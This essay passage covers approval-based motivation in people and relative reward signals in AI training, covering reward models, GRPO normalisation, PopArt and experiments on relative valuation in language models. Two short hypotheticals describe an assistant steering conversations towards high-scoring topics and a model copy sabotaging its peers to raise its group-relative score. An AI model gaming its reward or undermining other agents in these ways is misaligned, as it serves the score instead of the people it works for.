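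These results make it unlikely that people respond only to surprises, but they don't show that people respond to an absolute number of likes. In the Instagram analysis, "high" meant high for that person, so the analysis doesn't show whether someone who usually gets 100 likes posts more often than someone who usually gets 20. People with more followers seemed to get less value from each extra like, perhaps because they had become used to likes. Preliminary evidence from the forums also suggests that the likes other people receive may affect how people learn from their own. A 25-minute session is too short to show whether people would return to their old pace once a higher number of likes became normal.

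### Imagined approval

Byrnes argues that approval can motivate people even when nobody is giving it. In his theory of Approval Reward, which he set out in detail in 2025, we get an innate reward when other people feel good about us. The reward depends mainly on the feelings of friends and people we admire, and it is negative if they seem to feel bad about us.

Byrnes thinks this one mechanism explains several motives we usually describe separately. We want credit for helping people and try to avoid blame. We want people to like and admire us, which accounts for much of what looks like status-seeking. We also follow the norms of people we look up to, which is why a 13-year-old may copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

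The reward can also come from imagination, because learned associations feed into the brain's reward function. If the thought of a friend's approval resembles the real thing closely enough, it produces a much weaker version of the same reward, but one that is always available. Byrnes guesses that some people may think about how others see them as often as 10,000 times a day, sometimes without noticing. He thinks this is part of what we call pride. If your friends like baggy jeans, you can feel a little proud of wearing them while you're alone, because you briefly imagine your friends seeing you.

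He uses the same idea to explain how people see themselves. If you enjoy both reading in bed and walking alone, but your friends admire walkers and look down on readers, you'll probably come to see walking as something you truly want and reading as a bad habit. With different friends, the reverse might happen. Part of thinking of yourself as a walker is imagining how you would look to others, so the thought comes with some imagined approval.

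This definition doesn't refer to your own past or to anyone else's success. A friend's warmth towards you can give a reward of 8 today and 8 again tomorrow. In Byrnes's account of valence, you could also keep valuing that warmth just as much after it stopped being surprising. So the theory doesn't need a relative term to explain why people want approval, or why they feel pride when they're alone.

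Status is less straightforward, because people often admire someone for being better than others. If your friends admire only the best skateboarder in the group, you may practise to beat the others even though all you want is your friends' admiration. The comparison is part of your friends' standard, as it was for the evaluator who got used to good work. If they raise that standard, the approval you imagine may shrink too, because you base it on what you know about them.

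We could test for a separate desire for rank by changing how the friends give admiration. If they began to admire every skateboarder who could do a certain trick, a skateboarder moved only by Approval Reward should be happy to share the friends' admiration, while one who wanted to rank above the others would still mind when the others learned the trick.

We can't tell from the self-esteem experiments whether Approval Reward itself depends on expectations. Even if every thumbs up gave the same reward, self-esteem ratings that followed the prediction error would still be higher after an unexpected thumbs up than after an expected one. The approval in those experiments also came from strangers, whereas Byrnes's theory is mainly about people who matter to us. His theory is a hypothesis about the brain, supported mostly by everyday examples. It would be hard to test how often people imagine approval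 if they don't always notice themselves doing it.

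## What AI systems trained on relative scores learn

We can read an artificial learner's reference point in its training code, whereas we have to infer a person's from their ratings and choices. Two common ways of training language models, the programs behind chatbots, deliberately use comparisons. One learns what people like from their choices between pairs of answers. The other scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. If relative scores were enough to make an agent care about comparisons, we should expect to see it in these models.

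### Rewards learned from pairs of answers

Developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a *reward model*, a second network that gives any answer a number, so that its numbers predict people's choices. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B comes from Bradley and Terry (1952):

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

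Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's numbers for the two answers, and only their difference matters. Suppose people prefer careful work to quick work 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of about 2. Rewards of 8 and 6 fit these choices, and so do 3 and 1, or 1,008 and 1,006. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, the developer could add 100 to the reward for every answer to one prompt and the model would fit their choices just as well. A real reward model gives each prompt some overall level of reward, but that level comes from how the network generalises rather than from people's choices.

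The size of the difference between two answers' scores measures how much people agree on which is better, rather than how much better it is. If 99 people in 100 prefer the version without a spelling mistake, the difference is about 4.6. If 60 in 100 prefer a bold rewrite, the difference is about 0.4, even if those 60 like it far more than the original.

The missing level doesn't affect how an assistant should answer a given prompt, because a shift applies equally to every answer it could give. But if the assistant can influence which prompts it gets, it might steer conversations towards topics where the reward model's scores happen to be high. The assistant that rescaled two reviewers' scores made a similar mistake after discarding the difference between them, but in this case people's choices never contained such a difference.

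Once its training stops, a reward model still resembles fixed approval in that the score it gives an answer doesn't depend on the assistant's past or on any other answer. People compared answers to train the model, but the assistant receives a separate score for each answer. The zero point of that score is arbitrary for each prompt.

### Scoring an answer against its group

Training methods that subtract an expected reward often use another network to estimate it, which is expensive, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this expense. The model answers the same prompt several times, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores each answer. GRPO then computes

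A = (R − mean)/spread

where R is the answer's score, and the mean and spread (standard deviation) are those of the group. The update makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. The table shows three groups of four answers.

| Scores | Mean | Spread | A for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 8, 7 | 8 | 0.71 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
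| 10, 8, 8, 6 | 8 | 1.41 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

Subtracting the mean removes the difference between the first group and the second, and dividing by the spread removes the difference between the first and the third. If the answers were otherwise the same, all three groups would produce the same update.

The reference point is the model's current performance. Suppose an assistant usually earns 4 and once earns 8, so its group is 4, 4, 4, 8. The 8 gets an A of +1.73. Later, the assistant usually earns 10, and its group is 8, 10, 10, 10. The 8 now gets an A of −1.73. The training code doesn't store earlier groups, but it scores the same work as good at first and bad later, much as people did when they trained the virtual dog.

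### Why subtracting the mean is harmless

Williams's proof that baselines are harmless applies only when the baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent has just chosen. The group mean seems to break this condition because it includes the score of the answer it is compared with.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short proof that this makes no real difference. Let b be the average score of the *other* answers in a group of size G. Then

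R − mean = ((G − 1)/G)(R − b)

In the group 9, 8, 8, 7, the other three answers average 7.67, so the 9 is 1.33 above their average. Multiplying by 3/4 gives 1, which is also 9 minus the group mean of 8. Williams's condition holds for b, the average of the other answers, because b doesn't depend on the answer being scored. The factor of 3/4 only makes every step a quarter smaller, which a developer can offset by raising the learning rate.

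The model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, A is zero for every answer in either kind of group, so the model keeps the habits that produced them, good or bad. Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick estimate that they would make up 44 per cent of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates.

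Some developers discard silent groups, which makes the remaining scores harder to interpret. In a group of two with one right answer and one wrong, the right answer gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 whatever the prompt. But if the model solves that prompt one time in ten, a right answer beats its average by 0.9, and if it solves it nine times in ten, by only 0.1. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) derives this pattern for groups of any size. Right answers to hard prompts get too little credit, and right answers to easy enough prompts get too much. Dividing by the spread doesn't remove the bias. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the average over all groups, including silent ones, is still correct because the discarded groups would have added nothing to it.

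### Why dividing by the spread is different

Liu and colleagues point out that dividing by the spread of the scores gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model. Nearly all the answers to such a prompt get the same score, so the spread is small and dividing by it makes the update larger.

For right-or-wrong scores, Bay and Yearick work out the exact effect. The update for each prompt points from the average wrong answer towards the average right one. If k of the G answers are right, the spread is

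σ = √(k(G − k))/G

The update's length is proportional to σ² if the trainer only subtracts the mean, and to σ if the trainer also divides by the spread. The multipliers for groups of eight are as follows.

| Right answers out of 8 | Mean subtracted only | Also divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

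The division reduces the weight of an evenly split group from about 2.3 times that of a group with one right answer to about 1.5 times.

Dividing by the spread changes what the model learns to maximise. If p is the model's chance of solving a prompt, subtracting the mean alone leads it to maximise the average of p. With large groups, also dividing by the spread leads it to maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Raising p from 5 to 10 per cent adds 0.19 to this quantity, but raising it from 50 to 58 per cent adds only 0.16. So if a model could improve on only one of two such prompts, GRPO would favour the 5-point gain on the harder one, even though the 8-point gain would raise the average success rate more.

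With right-or-wrong scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation never makes a wrong answer look better than a right one to the same prompt. With other scores, it can favor the method that scores lower on average. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their original scores are. Suppose a safe method always earns 6, and a bold one earns 5 two times in three and 10 the third time. The bold method averages 6.67, but the safe one wins two comparisons in three, so GRPO with groups of two would teach the assistant to use the safe method. Subtracting the mean alone would teach it to use the bold method, because the size of each win would then count.

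People made the same kind of mistake in the transfer test, where they preferred frequent small wins to rare large ones. In training, the mistake fades as groups get larger, because the spread varies less between groups and dividing by it is closer to dividing by a constant. Developers commonly use groups of 8 or 16.

### How much the division matters in practice

The argument also applies to scores that aren't simply right or wrong. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states that the factor multiplying each prompt's update depends on the sampled answers and the current policy, so the expected update usually differs from the one for the original goal. Bay and Yearick estimate that, on Big-Math, the division raises the share of the total update that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. When they ran GRPO on 6,000 simulated prompts, the model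 improved on the hardest prompts with the division but stalled on them without it.

Results from experiments on real models are less consistent. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on competition mathematics with and without GRPO's normalisation. Their version, Dr. GRPO, produced much shorter wrong answers. But it removed two divisions, one by the spread and one by the length of the answer, so we can't credit the result to removing the first. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) has the same problem. Its model, with about a billion parameters, was trained on school arithmetic problems for 80 steps. Without either division, accuracy was 52.9 per cent in one run and 54.4 in another, compared with 52.6 for the standard method. The gap between the two runs was nearly as large as the bigger of their gains over the standard method.

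*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) separately tested the effect of dividing by the spread of rewards. Removing that division raised Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's scores by an average of 0.06 on tests of whether a model expresses its uncertainty faithfully. *RAGEN-2* (2026) suggests one reason the division might hurt. When the answers to a prompt differ little in reward, dividing by the spread also magnifies random noise in the update.

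*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) supports keeping the division by each prompt's spread, as a way to adapt the size of the learning step to each prompt, as many optimisation methods do. A trainer who wants similar scaling without favouring particular prompts can divide the whole batch by one shared spread, an option the paper includes as a comparison.

### Rescaling that keeps the original values

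An older algorithm, PopArt, shows that a learner can rescale its targets without losing the level. Van Hasselt and colleagues introduced it in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), for learners whose rewards may differ enormously in size. PopArt keeps a running centre μ and scale σ, and trains a network to predict the normalised target

(Y − μ)/σ

where Y is the target in the original units. If g is the network's output, the learner recovers the full value as

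f = σg + μ

Suppose μ is 7 and σ is 1. The assistant stores careful work, worth 8, as +1 and quick work, worth 6, as −1. A new client who gives much larger rewards then raises μ to 50 and σ to 20. If the assistant kept its stored numbers, it would value careful work at 20 × 1 + 50 = 70. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer of the network whenever μ or σ changes, so that f stays the same. The stored number for careful work becomes (8 − 50)/20 = −2.1 and the one for quick work becomes −2.2, which still convert back to 8 and 6.

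Researchers had suggested that a later stage in the brain might make this kind of correction. PopArt can make the correction because it keeps the two numbers used for rescaling. GRPO computes a mean and a spread for each group and discards them after one use.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended the method to an agent that learns many games at once. The agent learns from its latest experience, then updates μ and σ, then corrects the last layer. Each game has its own μ and σ, so a game with huge scores doesn't dominate the training. This scaling changes how much each game contributes to learning, as GRPO's division does for prompts, but the stored values remain in the original units.

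### Language models in the transfer test

The training code shows what a model learns from, but not how the trained model will treat rewards when it makes its own choices. In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) tested this with the same kind of transfer test that revealed relative values in people. Their prompts described the options as slot machines and listed the payouts from every earlier round. The models learned from this text alone, with no change to their networks, a process called in-context learning.

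Four chat models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B) did five tasks from human studies. Each model did each task 30 times with a standard prompt and 30 times with a comparison prompt, which also stated how the payouts in each round compared. The comparison prompt raised accuracy during learning from 74.6 to 81.5 per cent but lowered it in the transfer test from 77.1 to 73.4 per cent, a trade-off that people also show.

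The next table shows how often the models picked the machine that had usually beaten its original partners. The ideal column shows how often someone would pick that machine if they always chose the one with the higher average payout.

| Task | Ideal | Standard prompt | Comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses in euros | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6% |
| One point or nothing | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
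| Dollar payouts that vary around an average | 62.5% | 72.1% | 92.6% |
| Dollar payouts, in sets of two or three machines | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| Dollar payouts with fixed odds | 50.0% | 57.7% | 72.1% |

The rate was significantly above the ideal in two tasks with the standard prompt and in four with the comparison prompt. The fourth task could hardly reveal a bias, because the machine with the better record against its partners was nearly always the right choice.

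Some of the mistakes were large. With the comparison prompt, three of the models chose a machine that paid $18 on average far more often than one that paid $33, because the $18 machine had been the better of its pair and the $33 machine the worse of its pair. In a simpler version with only two pairs, GPT-4 chose a machine averaging $21 over one averaging $18 in just 1 of 57 runs.

Hayes and colleagues fitted the same kind of mixture that describes people's choices. The weight on the relative part averaged 0.11 with the standard prompt and 0.26 with the comparison prompt. For the people in Bavard and colleagues' experiment it was 0.50, though the tasks and fitting methods differed. In one task, with payouts of one point or nothing, the models' choices could be explained without relative values. The models learned faster from results that confirmed their current preference than from results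 that contradicted it (a learning rate of about 0.5 compared with less than 0.2), and this alone can favour the winner of each pair.

People have to remember past payouts, so it makes sense for them to store something simpler than the original amounts. The language models had every payout in front of them and could have averaged the numbers, but the prompt told them to answer without explaining. In an earlier study by Hayes and colleagues, telling the models to first estimate each machine's expected payout almost eliminated the bias. Hayes and colleagues ran these experiments in March and April 2024. A newer model that works through a problem before answering might calculate the averages without being told to, and so make fewer of these mistakes.

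Training by reward is unlikely to be the only cause. Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma 7B, a model trained only to predict text, on the third task in the table. It picked the machine with the better record 61 per cent of the time with the standard prompt, slightly below the ideal rate of 62.5 per cent, and 91 per cent of the time with the comparison prompt. So the wording of the prompt could produce a strong bias in a model that had not been trained on scores.

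The prompt's wording also changed the activity in Gemma's final hidden layer while it made its choices. With the standard prompt, 19 per cent of the 3,072 units examined reflected differences in absolute value and 3 per cent reflected differences in relative value. With the comparison prompt, the figures were 2 and 72 per cent. People's writing is full of comparisons, and a model that learns to continue it may learn to treat "this one paid more" as the important fact. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but it does show that the relative valuation comes from something other than relative rewards.

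### Signals that resemble prediction errors

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for prediction errors inside Llama 3 70B. In each round of their first task, the model chose left or right twice and then received a reward that depended on both choices. It played 100 separate runs of 30 rounds each and often found the best route by trial and error. A learner that uses temporal-difference errors predicted its choices better than one that considers only immediate rewards, and far better than one that repeats past choices.

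The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activity into simpler features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. When they switched off this single feature, the model did significantly worse at the task. Switching off the feature least related to the error didn't have the same effect.

In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of simple agents that were learning to reach a goal on a grid of 25 squares. Demircan and colleagues found features in Llama that had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agents' own prediction errors, and switching off four of them made Llama's predictions significantly less accurate. In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a sequence of places on a hidden map and predicted the next one. Its features again tracked temporal-difference errors, this time in predictions of which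 places would follow.

Demircan and colleagues attribute these signals to training on text, since the model's only objective was to predict the next word. Because the signals appear for another agent's rewards and for maps without rewards, they look like a general tool for learning from a sequence. Nothing in these tasks suggests that the model was trying to make the errors positive.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied models trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, along with several chat models. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would get the right answer. The probes could do this using less than 1 per cent of the model's units, which the researchers named value neurons. They also found units whose activity predicted how much each paragraph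 of a solution raised or lowered the chance of success, and called these dopamine neurons by analogy with the brain.

In a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, silencing the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent, averaged over four layers. Silencing the same number of random units left it at 74.6 per cent. Recall of facts, tested in one of those layers, hardly changed. When the models used the dopamine neurons' signal to choose among four possible next steps, they solved 72.3 per cent of the problems on average, compared with 66.1 per cent when they chose at random.

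This evidence for a reward system is weaker than you'd expect from the names. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the silenced units overlap with units that have unusually strong activity, which a network may need for other reasons. If a model's activity reveals that a step went wrong, researchers can also train a probe to read an error from it, whether or not the model uses one. And because similar value neurons turned up in several kinds of model, we can't conclude that training by reward created them.

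### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) came closest to studying the assistant that learns from an evaluator's approval. They had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as "include a metaphor", and a user replies only +1 or −1. They fed these conversations to Qwen3-8B, without writing any reward into the network, and compared its activity just before and just after the assistant satisfied the rule it had worked out. The difference gave them a direction in the network's activity, which they call the value axis.

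A high position on this axis correlated with confidence. On problems from a mathematics competition, Qwen's position dropped just before it wrote "Wait" or "Actually" and changed its approach. Pushing Qwen's activity up the axis made it change its approach less often, and pushing the activity down had the opposite effect. On programming problems, Qwen's position was higher for correct code than for code with errors.

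Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one word from a list. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Before training, the preferred word ranked highest on the axis among the listed words in 21 per cent of trials, close to chance. After training, it did so in 36.2 per cent. The change also affected coding, an unrelated task. When asked to use their favourite word in function and variable names, the trained models wrote code with fewer explanatory comments, as if they were more confident in it.

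So training on comparisons raised something that behaves like an estimate of success. This estimate is a level attached to a particular word, not a comparison with the model's past performance or with another model. It doesn't quite measure how much the model wants the word, either. When the researchers moved a word in the user's list higher on the axis, the model didn't pick that word more often, which suggests that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing itself.

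### A relative signal and an agent that cares about it

In GRPO, the number 1.41 exists only in the training code. The model writes each of its four answers without seeing the other three or any of their scores, and the code then adjusts the network. A wish to beat the other answers wouldn't help the model score higher, because it has no information about them and can only write the best answer it can.

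This would change if the four copies worked in a shared environment where they could affect each other. Suppose each would normally earn 8, but one spends some time interfering with the others. It earns 7 and they earn 4 each. The group mean falls to 4.75, so the saboteur gets a positive score of 2.25 before any division, although the group's total has dropped from 32 to 19. The baseline now depends on the action, which breaks Williams's condition, and the update reinforces rivalry. The evaluator would still score each piece of work on the same scale, so only the training setup would have changed.

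A reward that depends on the group can also lose its effect. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows that in a group of two, GRPO cancels any term that both answers share. If a trainer gives two answers the same bonus for differing from each other, subtracting the mean removes the bonus, so it doesn't train the model to vary its answers.

The evidence that models represent comparisons is reasonably good. Hayes and colleagues found relative values in both choices and network activity, and Demircan and colleagues found signals that follow prediction errors and affect what the model does. But none of these experiments made a model choose between a higher score and an improvement or a win over others. When GPT-4 picked the $18 machine over the $21 one, it had been told to earn as much as possible, so it probably misjudged which machine paid more. If it had valued the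 comparison for its own sake, telling it to work out the payouts first should have made less difference.

A more direct test would train two copies of one model on the same scores, subtracting the group mean for one and a fixed number for the other. The researchers would then offer each copy two jobs, one that pays a steady 8 and one whose pay climbs from 4 to 6, with every payment stated in advance. Both training methods push the policy in the same direction on average, so we should expect the copies to make the same choice after enough training. If both chose the climbing job, the preference would most likely have come from the text they first learned from. If only the copy trained with the group mean chose it, the relative signal would have produced a preference for improvement that we have no mathematical reason to expect.
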